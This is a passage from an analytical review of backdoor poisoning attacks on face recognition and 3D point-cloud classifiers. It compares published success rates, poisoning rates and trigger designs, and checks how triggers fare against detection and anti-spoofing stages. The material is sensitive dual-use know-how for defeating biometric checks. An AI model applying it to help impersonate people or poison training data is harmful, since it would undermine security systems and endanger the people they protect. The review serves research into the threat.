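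The evidence for this is mixed, even within that paper. Its researchers tested both methods on 62 people from the PubFig collection and 270 from a larger one, VGGFace2. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, tested both methods on 20 people from VGGFace2 and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The ranges below cover the networks in each experiment.

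| Test data | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | WaNet success (%) | ISSBA success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, 20 people | 1% | 80 | 3 | 1–88 |
| PubFig, 62 people | 10% | Up to about 450 | 20–27 | 11–99 |
| VGGFace2, 270 people | 10% | Up to about 13,500 | 99.7–100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 1% | 500 | 8–48 | 1 |

Both methods did well on the larger set of faces and struggled on the objects, which suggests that faces were not the main obstacle. *MakeupAttack* attributes the failures on PubFig to a shortage of images. In *SoK* (2023), a comparison of triggers on general images, WaNet reached a success rate of at most 12% and ISSBA at most 50% with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Faint triggers therefore seem to need many poisoned examples whatever the pictures show. Faces may still make these triggers somewhat harder to learn, but none of these experiments compared faces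 and objects with equal numbers of images.

The claim looks stronger for two other methods in *MakeupAttack*. Averaged over three networks, a faint wave pattern succeeded 11% of the time on PubFig and 49% on VGGFace2, and a simulated reflection succeeded 25% and 68% of the time. But these are clean-label attacks, which can only poison photographs of the target, and one person supplies only 1.6% of the PubFig images and 0.4% of the VGGFace2 images. The low rates may therefore be due more to this restriction than to the use of faces. On VGGFace2, both methods passed 99% on one of the networks.

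In the *MakeupAttack* experiments, ISSBA lowered average clean accuracy from 89% to 69% on PubFig and from 99% to 77% on VGGFace2, which a victim would surely notice. The size of the drop may depend on the set-up, because Gao and colleagues saw a drop of only about one percentage point when they poisoned far fewer images. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced ISSBA in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* and reported that it was effective. Their tests included 100 people from another face collection, MS-Celeb-1M, with 10% of the data poisoned.

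A carefully designed faint trigger can also work on faces with few poisoned images. Gao and colleagues used a clean model to choose which pixels to alter and how. Their trigger changed at most a tenth of the pixels, each by no more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. With 80 poisoned photographs, it succeeded 96% of the time on both networks, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. However, they designed the trigger using the whole training set and, in these tests, a clean model of the same type as the victim's, and a data donor might have neither.

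### Would anyone notice the faint ones?

Gao and colleagues showed 20 participants sets of five pictures, one of which carried the trigger, and asked them to pick out the modified one. The participants chose correctly 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the trigger is hard to see, though it is unclear from the survey's description whether the pictures showed faces or objects.

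*WaNet* (2021) did less well in a stricter test, in which its developers explained the attack to participants before showing them a mixture of clean and warped traffic signs. The participants missed 39% of the warped signs. People might be better at spotting warped faces, since they look at faces all day, but the study did not test this.

Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for such tests. One common score, structural similarity, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and gives identical pictures a 1. As with the Chamfer distance for point clouds, a small but obvious change can still score well. Gao and colleagues measured 0.975 for WaNet on faces and 0.965 for a plainly visible solid white square. Random noise blended in at a strength of 0.2 scored only 0.538, although Chen and colleagues had found a similar pattern hard to notice.

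### Eyebrows, beards and make-up

If people are very familiar with faces, an attacker may do better with a change that looks ordinary than with one that is hard to see. *Backdoors hidden in facial features* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced BHF2, a method that places triggers inside masks shaped like eyebrows and beards. A second version, BHF2N, uses an AI tool to make the result look more natural. Both work as black-box attacks.

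The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on two face recognition networks, DeepID1 and VGGFace, and lowered their accuracy by as little as 0.01% and 0.02%. *Embedding Backdoors as the Facial Features* (2020), an earlier paper on BHF2, also reports a success rate of up to 100% on DeepID1. To support their claim that the attack is stealthy, Xue and colleagues report that the altered photographs had a structural similarity of up to 98.8% to the originals and a pixel change rate as low as 0.16%.

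All of these figures are best cases and may come from different triggers, so the trigger that changed the fewest pixels may not be the one that always worked. A high similarity score also doesn't show that the eyebrows look natural, for the same reason that it doesn't rule out a white square.

Make-up changes more of the face but is just as ordinary. *MakeupAttack* uses a neural network to copy a make-up style from a reference picture onto each poisoned photograph. With 10% of the data poisoned, it had the following results, averaged over three networks:

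| Data | Clean accuracy without attack (%) | Clean accuracy with attack (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 62 people | 89.0 | 89.4 | 96.0 |
| VGGFace2, 270 people | 98.7 | 98.4 | 99.8 |

A plain visible patch succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on both collections, so the advantage of make-up is how it looks. The paper supports its claim that the make-up looks natural mainly with example pictures, even though it warns that people notice subtle changes to a face. Ordinary make-up might also activate the backdoor by accident, as hats and scarves did with the bandana backdoor, but the reported experiments do not test this.

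The attacker also needs more access than the paper's "black-box" label implies, and more than an ordinary contributor of training data would have. In the full method, the attacker repeatedly compares the partly trained model's internal features for faces wearing make-up with those for the target, then adjusts the make-up and replaces the poisoned photographs before training continues.

The researchers also tested a simpler version that fixes the make-up before training. It succeeded 95.4% of the time on PubFig and 99.7% on VGGFace2, so a donor could probably succeed about as often. The main drawback was lower clean accuracy on PubFig, at 85.1% instead of 89.4%.

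### Filters and real smiles

A smile trigger is digital if software produces it and physical if a person does. Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos tested both kinds in *FaceHack* (2020), but in separate experiments with different data, networks and goals.

The digital version used four filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app, on pictures of ten celebrities from VGGFace2. The backdoor was meant to make the model mistake one particular person for one specific other person whenever the filter was present. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

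| Filter | 10% poisoned | 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Old age | 94 / 70 | 90 / 85 |
| Young age | 94 / 67 | 93 / 95 |
| Make-up | 93 / 58 | 93 / 68 |
| Smile | 91 / 82 | 90 / 89 |

These success rates were probably measured on very few photographs, because the unrounded figures at 15% poisoning match fractions such as 18 out of 19 and 17 out of 20. A sample that small cannot show which filter works best. The make-up filter did much worse than the make-up in the later study, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why.

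Sarkar and colleagues used two image hashes to judge how stealthy the filters were. Each hash shrinks a picture to a small greyscale version and summarises it in 64 bits, and the similarity score is the share of bits that match. All four filters scored 92% to 97%, while two different photographs of the same person scored about 50%, so the filters leave the overall picture intact.

The scores do not show that viewers would miss the filters. On one of the two hashes, purple sunglasses and the old-age filter both scored 92.2%. The hashes discard colour and most fine detail, including much of what makes sunglasses or wrinkles noticeable. Sarkar and colleagues argue more persuasively that filtered pictures are normal on social media. A dating site might well accept a profile picture with smoother skin, but a border guard would not expect a filtered picture.

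The second experiment required photographs of people with natural expressions, so the researchers used CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures labeled by identity and expression. They wanted the model to identify anyone with the trigger expression as the target. They retrained an existing network on about 20 photographs per person and again recorded clean accuracy and attack success.

| Expression | 33% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
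|---|---|---|
| Smile | 94 / 70 | 94 / 90 |
| Arched eyebrows | 87 / 40 | 86 / 70 |
| Narrowed eyes | 96 / 70 | 94 / 60 |
| Slightly open mouth | 96 / 30 | 96 / 80 |

The test set contained only ten photographs with the expression, so each one changes the success rate by ten percentage points. One of the ten probably showed the target and would count as a success even without a backdoor. The poisoning rates are also far higher than in the other studies here. At most, the experiment shows that a network can learn to treat a smile as a trigger.

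A smile is a poor hidden trigger because users would soon notice its effect. The attack trains the model on expressionless faces labeled with the correct names and smiling faces labeled with the target's name, so anyone who smiled at the camera would be likely to pass as the target. The clean accuracy of 94% does not reflect these misidentifications because the researchers excluded photographs with the trigger expression from the clean set. Rarer expressions would cause fewer accidental matches, but the attacker would have to collect enough examples of them.

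### Recognising a feature is not recognising a person

Some studies of face images attack a model that predicts a person's attributes, such as age, emotion or race, rather than their identity. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022), for example, divides the CelebA photographs into eight categories based on attributes. On this task, ISSBA succeeded 99.9% of the time, with 10% of the data poisoned and a clean accuracy of 79%. This shows that a faint trigger can work on pictures of faces, but not that it would let one person pass for another, because the model never has to tell apart the many people within a category.

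The same limit applies to the main results of *FIDA*, from August 2026. The attacker in this study supplies a network that has already learned general features of faces, and the victim trains a small classifier on top of it with clean data. There is therefore no poisoning rate in the usual sense. The researchers drew four triggers onto the photographs by software and measured how often a classifier with five race categories gave the attacker's answer:

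| Drawn trigger | Clean accuracy (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thick eyebrows | 76.9 | 99.8 |
| Red lips | 76.7 | 98.7 |
| Glasses | 75.5 | 96.1 |
| Beard | 75.8 | 81.9 |

Without the attack, the model's accuracy on clean images was 76.3%, so the backdoor barely reduced it. The eyebrows also succeeded as a trigger at least 99% of the time in emotion and age classifiers built on the same network. The paper describes the triggers as subtle, but the reported tests measure success and resistance to automatic defences, not whether people notice the drawing.

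*FIDA* also tested whether the eyebrow trigger is effective in poor-quality images. Random pixel noise mostly left the backdoor working, but strong blur and JPEG compression substantially reduced its success. The model still classified clean faces comparatively well under compression. These results weaken the paper's argument that such triggers should still work well when captured by a camera. The sunglasses and bandana backdoors withstood both blur and compression.

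## Do the results hold for systems that compare faces instead of sorting them?

The results hold only in part. A network that compares faces can learn a backdoor, even from poisoned data alone, but the backdoor usually makes the network match two people who wear the same trigger. To exploit this, an attacker needs an accomplice who registers with the system while wearing the trigger. The other stages of a deployed system also stop some triggers, although an attacker can plant a backdoor in those stages too.

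### One photograph's path through the system

An open-set system has no output for person A, so an attacker can't use false labels to tie the sunglasses to one. Person A may not even appear in the training data. The network that computes the embeddings is also only one of several stages in the system.

In *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built 20 complete systems from two face detectors, two anti-spoofing models and five embedding networks. When someone with a small patterned patch on their face as the trigger stands in front of one of these systems, the detector first has to find the face and mark points such as the eyes. It may fail if the patch hides too much. The system then rotates and scales the picture to put the eyes in a standard position, which changes the size and angle of the patch.

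Next, an anti-spoofing model classifies the face as a live person or as a printed photograph or screen, and an odd patch may make rejection more likely. If the face passes, the embedding network converts a picture of only 112 by 112 pixels into an embedding of 512 numbers, which the system compares with the one it stored at enrolment.

### Why closed-set attacks do badly

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, took attacks that work on closed-set models and tested them on this harder task. They trained well-known face recognition networks on data that included poisoned examples, sorting faces among 5 to 100 people, and then used the networks' embeddings to compare faces.

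The table shows some results with 100 people in the training data. The researchers set the acceptance threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people would wrongly match. Each entry gives the percentage of genuine pairs the system accepted, then the percentage of photographs with the trigger that matched the target.

| Trigger | ArcFace | MagFace |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, added digitally | 43 / 77 | 17 / 5 |
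| Sunglasses, real | 49 / 47 | 47 / 19 |
| Hat | 48 / 73 | 44 / 25 |
| Red square | 34 / 65 | 12 / 1 |

The triggers mostly failed on both MagFace and FaceNet. On FaceNet, the hat, the red square and the digital sunglasses had success rates of 3% to 20%. The attack appeared to work better on ArcFace, but that system rejected more than half of its genuine users, so it would not be put into service.

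These failures may be due more to the small number of people in training than to the poisoned data. With the digital sunglasses, the share of genuine pairs that ArcFace accepted rose steadily from 4% with five people in training to 43% with 100. A network trained to tell only a few people apart is unlikely to produce useful embeddings of anyone else. The experiment therefore shows that the usual closed-set method transfers poorly, but it doesn't show that poisoned data would fail in a network trained on thousands of people.

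Voth and colleagues changed the loss function to solve the problem. One part preserves normal behaviour on faces without the trigger, and the other teaches the network to give faces with the trigger the embedding the attacker wants. They present this as an effective attack on open-set systems, but the attacker must be able to choose the loss function, and someone who only donates data can't do that.

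### Poisoned data can be enough

Le Roux and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to change the loss. They added a trigger to 5% of the training photographs, labelled those photographs as one person and retrained embedding networks already trained on thousands of people. The success rate was at or close to 100% on all five network designs, and the networks that trained properly recognised clean faces about as well as before.

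Here, success is measured differently, as the share of pairs of different people, both carrying the trigger, that the system accepts as the same person. A small example with two numbers per embedding shows why neither person has to appear in the training data. Say the network gives Anna the embedding (1, 0) and Ben (0, 1). These are at right angles, so their cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two directions agree, is 0 and they don't match. The false labels have trained the network to map every face with the trigger to one region. With the trigger, Anna might get (0.8, −0.6) and Ben (0.6, −0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and would match under almost any threshold.

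So if Anna enrols with the trigger, Ben can later wear it to pass as Anna, but not as a colleague who enrolled normally. This attack is weaker than the one on the ten-employee model, where the target didn't need to cooperate. Anyone who checked Anna's stored photograph would also see the trigger.

With a small patch as the trigger, poisoning only 0.05% of the training photographs was enough for the attack to succeed more than 99% of the time on one network. At 0.01%, it succeeded at most 4% of the time. The network was trained on batches of 1,024 photographs, so at the lower rate a poisoned photograph appeared about once every ten batches. Le Roux and colleagues think the network lost its learned response to the trigger between one appearance and the next. If so, the poisoning rate needed depends on the training set-up and may be different in other systems.

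### How many triggers survive the whole system

To measure success in a complete system, Le Roux and colleagues multiplied three rates: how often the detector found the face, how often the anti-spoofing model let it through, and how often the remaining pairs matched. They placed one backdoor at a time, in the detector, the anti-spoofing model or the embedding network. These are some of the results for one of the 20 systems, in percent:

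| Stage with the backdoor | Trigger | Face found | Judged live | Pairs matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaces the eyes and mouth | Wave pattern | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
| Detector, sees a face that isn't there | Square of waves | 99.9 | 72.7 | 98.8 | 71.8 |
| Anti-spoofing | Wave pattern | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Anti-spoofing | Digital glasses | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
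| Anti-spoofing | Small patch | 99.3 | 43.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Embedding network | Wave pattern | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
| Embedding network | Small patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |

The small patch shows why testing a single network can mislead. It caused a match in 97.8% of the pairs that reached the backdoored embedding network, but the anti-spoofing model stopped about four in five of the faces that carried it. Another pattern, computed to activate a particular part of the anti-spoofing model, worked every time in isolation but only 0.2% of the time in the full system, probably because the alignment step damaged it.

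The wave pattern did much better, but the backdoor may explain little of its success. The clean embedding network in the third row of the table still matched 89.6% of pairs of different people with the same waves across their faces, while the backdoored network in the sixth row matched 95.3%. The clean network was tested on spoofed faces and the backdoored one on live faces, but if 89.6% also held for live faces, a system with no backdoor would be fooled about 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the backdoored one. The backdoor's effect is clearer with the patch, since the clean network matched only 2.9% of pairs that carried it.

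The waves are also quite visible. The researchers blended them in at a strength of 0.3, stronger than the Hello Kitty pattern that Xinyun Chen and colleagues could see in their photographs. When a detector backdoor used waves of about half that strength to misplace the eyes and mouth, overall success dropped from 93.4% to 7.8%.

The most successful backdoor was in the detector, which finds faces but does not identify them. The backdoor made the detector mark the eyes and mouth as though the face were tilted by 30 degrees, so the alignment step produced a crooked face. The later stages had not learned to handle such faces, and the embedding network produced similar embeddings for different people's crooked, wave-covered faces. An organisation that checks only its embedding network could therefore miss the most successful backdoor.

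The overall figures may overstate the attacker's chances because they count the probability of passing the detector and the anti-spoofing model only once, and the accomplice's enrolment photograph may have to pass the same checks. If each photograph had one attempt and the two passed independently, the overall figure of 71.3% for waves in the embedding network would fall to about 53%. An accomplice could probably try again, however, so the published figure is a fair estimate of the attack's success rate once enrolment has worked.

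Results for one system may not carry over to another that has an extra stage. When the researchers added a model that rejects poor-quality photographs, overall success was 51% for a small patch and 30% for waves. Before they added it, waves had succeeded more often than the patch.

### A sticky note in front of a camera

All the figures in the table come from digital triggers. To test a physical trigger, Le Roux and colleagues trained an embedding network with pictures of a beige sticky note, which worked 100% of the time as a digital trigger. They then photographed ten people holding a real note, nine times over two days, and ran the photos through a full system.

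About 70% of pairs taken on the same day matched, but only about 20% of pairs taken on different days did. The second figure is more realistic, because an attacker will usually impersonate someone on a later day than they enrolled, under different light. The note also stopped working when a hand covered two or more of its sides, or when someone drew a large circle on it.

A printed trigger aimed at the face detector was more successful. The detector identified the printed pattern itself as a face, and the system matched two such "faces" more than 95% of the time. This is easier than changing how the system recognizes a person, since both photographs show the same piece of paper, but anyone watching the camera would see somebody holding up the paper.

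### Poisoning the check for live faces

In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to poison the training data of anti-spoofing models without leaving visible traces. Their trigger is a particular picture of a face on a screen, which the model should reject. They used a neural network to hide features of this picture in photographs of live people, so that the model would learn to treat those features as signs of a live face. The poisoned photographs look almost unchanged and keep their correct label, "live".

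The attack reached 100% success against two anti-spoofing models on one dataset, SiW, but at most 43% on another, OULU-NPU. It needed very high poisoning rates: 50% and 60% on SiW, and 80% on OULU-NPU. The paper calls the attack a realistic threat, but an ordinary data donor is unlikely to be able to replace half of a company's training data. In one of the two successful cases on SiW, the average error rate on ordinary tests also rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which the company might notice.

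With a visible trigger and false labels, Le Roux and colleagues needed to poison only 10% of the data to get past their anti-spoofing models, tested in isolation, at least 99.9% of the time. Hiding the poison seems to have made the attack much harder here, although the two studies used different data and models.

### Some pairs of people are easier than others

An attacker may want to impersonate a specific person who isn't an accomplice. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, studied how much the outcome depends on who the impostor and victim are. The attack added a digital checkerboard patch to the impostor's cheek and labelled the altered images as the victim. The network, FaceNet, was trained on 70% of a collection of almost 500,000 photographs of more than 10,000 celebrities, using a loss designed for open-set recognition.

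Unnervik chose 16 people and trained a separate network for every pair of impostor and victim, 240 in all. A network counted as backdoored only if it scored at least 80% on each of four measures: overall clean accuracy, attack success, accuracy on the impostor without the patch, and accuracy on the victim. The last two are needed because a network that stops recognizing one person in 10,000 loses almost no overall accuracy, even though that person would be locked out.

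By this standard, 94 of the 240 attempts succeeded, or 39%. No one could impersonate two of the 16 people, while 11 of 15 attempts succeeded for each of three others. The best impostors succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts and the worst in one.

Attempts succeeded more often when the victim was a woman (49%) than a man (29%), and more often for Black victims (62%) than for Asian (43%), Indian (27%) or white victims (25%). These differences are weak evidence that gender or ethnicity itself affects success, because there were only four people in each ethnic group. The four Black celebrities also had between 134 and 492 photographs each, compared with a dataset average of about 50. The number of photographs seemed to matter more, and the attack worked best with around 100.

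Success also depended on the trigger. In a smaller test, a picture of a flower tattoo worked in all seven networks, the checkerboard in three of five, a small white square in one of five and an eyebrow in none of three. The eyebrow result contrasts with near-perfect scores for eyebrow triggers in some closed-set studies, but it comes from only three attempts, judged by a stricter criterion.

The network was built for open-set use, but the test photographs were of people in its training data. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker could impersonate somebody who enrolled after training.

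### When the attacker's own face is the trigger

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a network to accept one person's face as a match for anybody's. Nothing is added to the face, so there is no separate trigger to notice, and the victims don't have to appear in the training data.

The network receives two photographs and estimates the probability that they show the same person. The attacker, who controls the whole training process, replaces one photograph in some of the training pairs with a photograph of their own face and labels the pair "same person". Each of the three researchers played the attacker, using ten photographs of themselves for training and three others for testing, taken with different cameras and in different light. The table shows how often they passed as each of 5,749 people,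 none of whom were in the training data. The ranges cover the results for the three researchers and, for single attempts, for each test photograph.

| Poisoned pairs (%) | Success in one attempt (%) | Success within three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6–1.8 | 1.5–2.7 |
| 1 | 56–79 | 84–86 |
| 2 | 82–97 | 95–99 |
| 3 | 85–98 | 99 |

Clean accuracy was 94.5% without the attack and at least 93.1% with it. The row for clean networks shows that these faces rarely matched other people's by accident, which makes the result convincing. The weakest test photograph showed its subject from the side, while most of that person's training photographs were taken from the front. A real face should pass an anti-spoofing check more easily than a patch or a mask, but the experiment didn't include such a check.

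The attack may not work on the kind of system described above. Guo and colleagues trained only the layers that compare two sets of features and left the part of the network that computes those features unchanged. The comparison layers can learn to output "same person" whenever the attacker's face is involved. Many modern systems have no such layers because they compare embeddings with a fixed formula such as cosine similarity.

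With a fixed formula, the attacker's embedding would have to be close to everyone else's at once, which is hard. If n people have embeddings at right angles to one another, the highest cosine similarity a single embedding can have with all of them is 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two people and 0.1 for 100. If the system required at least 0.4, one embedding could match at most six people. Real embeddings aren't exactly at right angles, but a good network keeps different people's embeddings well apart.

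Le Roux and colleagues tried a universal match of this kind on their embedding networks, using an added trigger instead of a bare face. Even when they also changed the loss function, the success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and it was highest in the networks that had trained least well.

### Poisoning the database of enrolled faces

An attacker with an accomplice may not need to tamper with the training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIBA, which poisons the database of enrolled faces. An insider registers while wearing a specially designed trigger, and others can then pass as the insider by wearing the same one. The paper calls this a backdoor attack, but it leaves the network unchanged, so it isn't one in the sense used elsewhere in this report. In tests on six face recognition models, five commercial services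 and three devices, the success rate reached 100% in some settings.

That is a best case. When Le Roux and colleagues tested a FIBA pattern on the same full system as the triggers in the table above, the clean embedding network matched 97% of the pairs that reached it, but the anti-spoofing model let only 25% of the faces through. The attack succeeded 24% of the time overall, slightly more than the 20% for the small patch with a backdoored embedding network. An attacker who has an insider and a good enough pattern may therefore gain little by poisoning the embedding network as well.

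## What can serve as a trigger in a cloud of points?

A small cluster of extra points near an object can serve as a trigger, and so can a slight rotation of the whole object. Both ideas date from 2021, when two papers at the same computer vision conference each claimed to present the first backdoor attack on point clouds. In *PointBA*, Li and colleagues tried both triggers, aiming to have any object with either one classified as the target. Xiang and colleagues used only the cluster and attacked one source class at a time, but they positioned the cluster much more carefully.

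Point clouds have no pixel grid, so an attacker can't stamp the same coloured square on the same corner of every example. The attacker has to add, delete or move points instead. Xiang and colleagues chose to add them. The effect of deleting or moving points depends on the points an object already has, which makes it hard to give every poisoned example the same pattern. An attacker who adds points can put the same small cluster beside a chair, a vase or a pedestrian. A rotation also avoids the problem, because it applies one rule to every point.

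### One formula for both triggers

Li and colleagues describe both of their triggers with a single formula:

$$G(X) = \big(I - \mathrm{Diag}(\delta)\big)\,XA + \mathrm{Diag}(\delta)\,B$$

X is the original cloud, a table with one row per point and three columns for the coordinates. A is a 3 × 3 matrix that transforms the whole cloud, for instance by rotating it. B is a table of the same size as X that holds the points of the added object. δ is a list with a 0 or 1 for each point, and Diag(δ) is a matrix with that list on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. The result keeps the transformed original point where δ is 0 and replaces it with the point from B where δ is 1, so the total number of points stays the same.

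Both triggers can be applied to a cloud of three points, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the ball trigger, A is the identity matrix, so nothing rotates. If δ is (0, 0, 1) and the third row of B is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), the trigger replaces the third point with (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and leaves the first two unchanged. For the rotation trigger, δ is all zeros, so B has no effect. A rotation of 10° about the z-axis moves (1, 0, 0) to about (0.98, 0.17, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to about (−0.17, 0.98, 0), but doesn't move (0, 0, 1) because it lies on the axis.

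The paper also derives an upper limit on how far a trigger moves the points in total:

$$\|G(X) - X\| \;\le\; \sigma(A^{\top} - I)\,\|X\| + r\,\|\delta\|_1$$

Here ‖X‖ is the sum of the points' distances from the origin, and σ is the furthest the transformation can move a point, as a fraction of its distance from the origin. The last term multiplies the number of replaced points, ‖δ‖₁, by r, the greatest distance between a replaced point and its substitute. For a rotation of 10°, σ is about 0.17, so the limit for a cloud of 1,024 points at an average distance of 0.5 from the origin is about 89. A ball that replaces 30 points, each with a point at most 1 away, has a limit of 30. By this measure the ball is the smaller change, although people notice it much more easily.

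### How well the ball and the rotation work

Li and colleagues scaled each cloud of 1,024 points to fit a cube with sides of length 1. The ball had a radius of 0.05 and sat near one corner of the cube. The rotation was 10°. They picked 5% of the training objects at random from outside the target class, applied the trigger and changed the labels to the target, which was "table" in ModelNet10, "toilet" in ModelNet40 and "lamp" in ShapeNetPart. They then trained four networks from scratch, including PointCNN, another design that combines information from neighbouring points. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, first for the ball and then for the rotation.

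| Network | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.5 / 95.5 | 99.3 / 93.2 | 100 / 99.6 |
| PointNet++ | 97.5 / 95.2 | 98.6 / 94.7 | 99.1 / 94.5 |
| DGCNN | 100 / 94.8 | 100 / 97.5 | 99.5 / 99.9 |
| PointCNN | 97.8 / 95.8 | 97.0 / 93.1 | 97.5 / 100 |

The ball trigger succeeded at least 97% of the time and the rotation trigger at least 93%, across all the networks and datasets tested. Clean accuracy was at most about 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a model trained without poisoned data.

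Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) got similar results in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* when they repeated both attacks on the same datasets and networks with 10% of the data poisoned. The ball trigger succeeded 99% to 100% of the time and the rotation 91% to 98%. Clean accuracy fell further than in the original study, by up to 2.7 points with the ball and 3.8 with the rotation, perhaps because they poisoned twice as much of the data.

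The rotation can be smaller than 10°. The table shows the success rate at each angle and how far the rotation would move a point half a metre from the axis, such as the edge of a small tabletop.

| Rotation | 1.25° | 2.5° | 5° | 10° | 20° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 27.9 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Movement (cm) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 17.4 | 34.2 |

Success rose steeply up to 5° and then levelled off, so an attacker gains almost nothing from a more obvious rotation. The success rate at 1.25° is inflated because Li and colleagues counted every test object, including those that belong to the target class, tables. The clean accuracies in this test, between 92% and 93%, suggest that it used ModelNet10, where about a tenth of the objects are tables. If the model recognised those correctly, the rotation made it misclassify only about 20% of the rest as tables.

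All of these results depend on the objects' common orientation, and random rotation during training can undo the attack.

The exact form of the trigger made little difference. *Appendix of "PointBA"* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a cube and a cylinder both succeeded at least 97.9% of the time on PointNet++, and that rotations about the other two axes did slightly better than the rotation used in the main tests. Even a single point out of 1,024, which would hardly affect the Chamfer distance, worked about 97% of the time. This fits the way these networks summarise an object, because they keep each feature's largest value, which can come from one point.

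### The position of the ball matters

A trigger's position matters much more than its shape. Shan, Lian and Wang (2025), in *STONE*, trained PointNet on ModelNet10 with a ball at one fixed position as the trigger, and the attack succeeded almost every time with the ball there. When they moved the ball at test time, the success rate tended to fall with distance, and it dropped to about 5% once the ball had moved by roughly a quarter to a third of the width of the box. (The paper gives the distance as 0.26, but its listed coordinates imply 0.35.) The model had therefore learned to respond to points in a particular region, not to balls in general.

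The dirty-label attack in *PointBA* still worked when the ball's size and position varied at random, but Li and colleagues varied them in the poisoned training examples as well as in the tests, so the model could learn to respond to the ball in a range of positions. An attacker who wants to place a real ball by hand would presumably need to vary the training examples in the same way.

Shan and colleagues used the sensitivity to position to plant several backdoors at once. They assigned each of four regions to a different target class, so the same ball could make the network misclassify an object as any of the four, depending on the ball's position. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was above 90% for most combinations of target class, network and dataset.

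### Choosing the position with a second model

Xiang and colleagues' attacker is only a data donor and has to choose the trigger without seeing the victim's model. The trigger is a set of added points, described by a location c and each point's offset u from it:

$$V = \{\,u_1 + c,\; u_2 + c,\; \dots,\; u_{n'} + c\,\}$$

The poisoned cloud is simply the original cloud together with V, so the points are additional and do not replace others.

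To choose c, the attacker trains a separate model, called a surrogate, on a small dataset of their own. Suppose the source class is chairs and the target is "toilet". The attacker looks for the location closest to the chairs, on average, where adding a point raises the surrogate's average probability for "toilet" by at least two percentage points. A cluster at that location probably also makes the victim's model slightly more likely to classify a chair as a toilet, since both models are trained on the same kind of data. The victim's model then has less to learn from the poisoned examples.

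An effect of two percentage points would not fool any reasonable classifier that had not been poisoned, but requiring a larger effect tends to place the cluster further from the object. A system that cuts objects out of a street scene draws a box round each one, so a cluster outside the box would be lost. Xiang and colleagues varied the required effect between 0.5 and 20 percentage points for one pair of classes. Success generally rose with the requirement but was always at least 89%, so the attacker can keep the cluster close with little loss of success.

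The attacker also matches the cluster's density to the object's. A laser scanner samples its surroundings at fairly regular intervals, so the points on a real ball would be about as far apart as those on the pedestrian holding it. A much denser digital cluster would look artificial, and outlier removal might delete it. Xiang and colleagues calculated each point's average distance to its four nearest neighbours, then chose the ball's radius so that these distances in the cluster were close to the median for the object. With a fixed number of points on the ball, doubling the radius doubles the distances between them, so the attacker can find a radius that fits each object.

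They tested four versions of the cluster: a regular sphere of 32 points with a fixed radius, random points on a sphere, random points inside a ball, and a half sphere, which imitates the side of a ball that faces the scanner. They skipped the density matching for the regular sphere.

### Thirty-six attacks

Xiang and colleagues tested 36 attacks, combining each of four versions of the cluster with each of nine pairs of source and target classes (seven from ModelNet40 and two from KITTI). They tried each attack on three networks, and all 108 success rates were 87% or higher.

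| Network | ModelNet40, average (lowest), % | KITTI, average (lowest), % |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 95.2 (90.0) | 92.8 (87.3) |
| PointNet++ | 95.5 (88.0) | 92.8 (87.6) |
| DGCNN | 94.2 (87.0) | 95.2 (90.6) |

The surrogate was always a PointNet, so the attack carried over to the two other designs with little or no loss. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. Some of the success rates were measured on few objects. For example, the rates for cones misclassified as lamps are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 test cones, so one cone would change the rate by five percentage points.

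On KITTI, the trigger made the networks classify people as vehicles 96% of the time and vehicles as people 91% of the time, averaged over networks and clusters. The clean models were at least 99.5% accurate, so they would rarely have made these mistakes without the trigger. The 32 added points also made up 11% of each KITTI object after the attack, compared with 1.5% of each ModelNet40 object. KITTI objects originally had 256 points, while ModelNet40 objects had 2,048.

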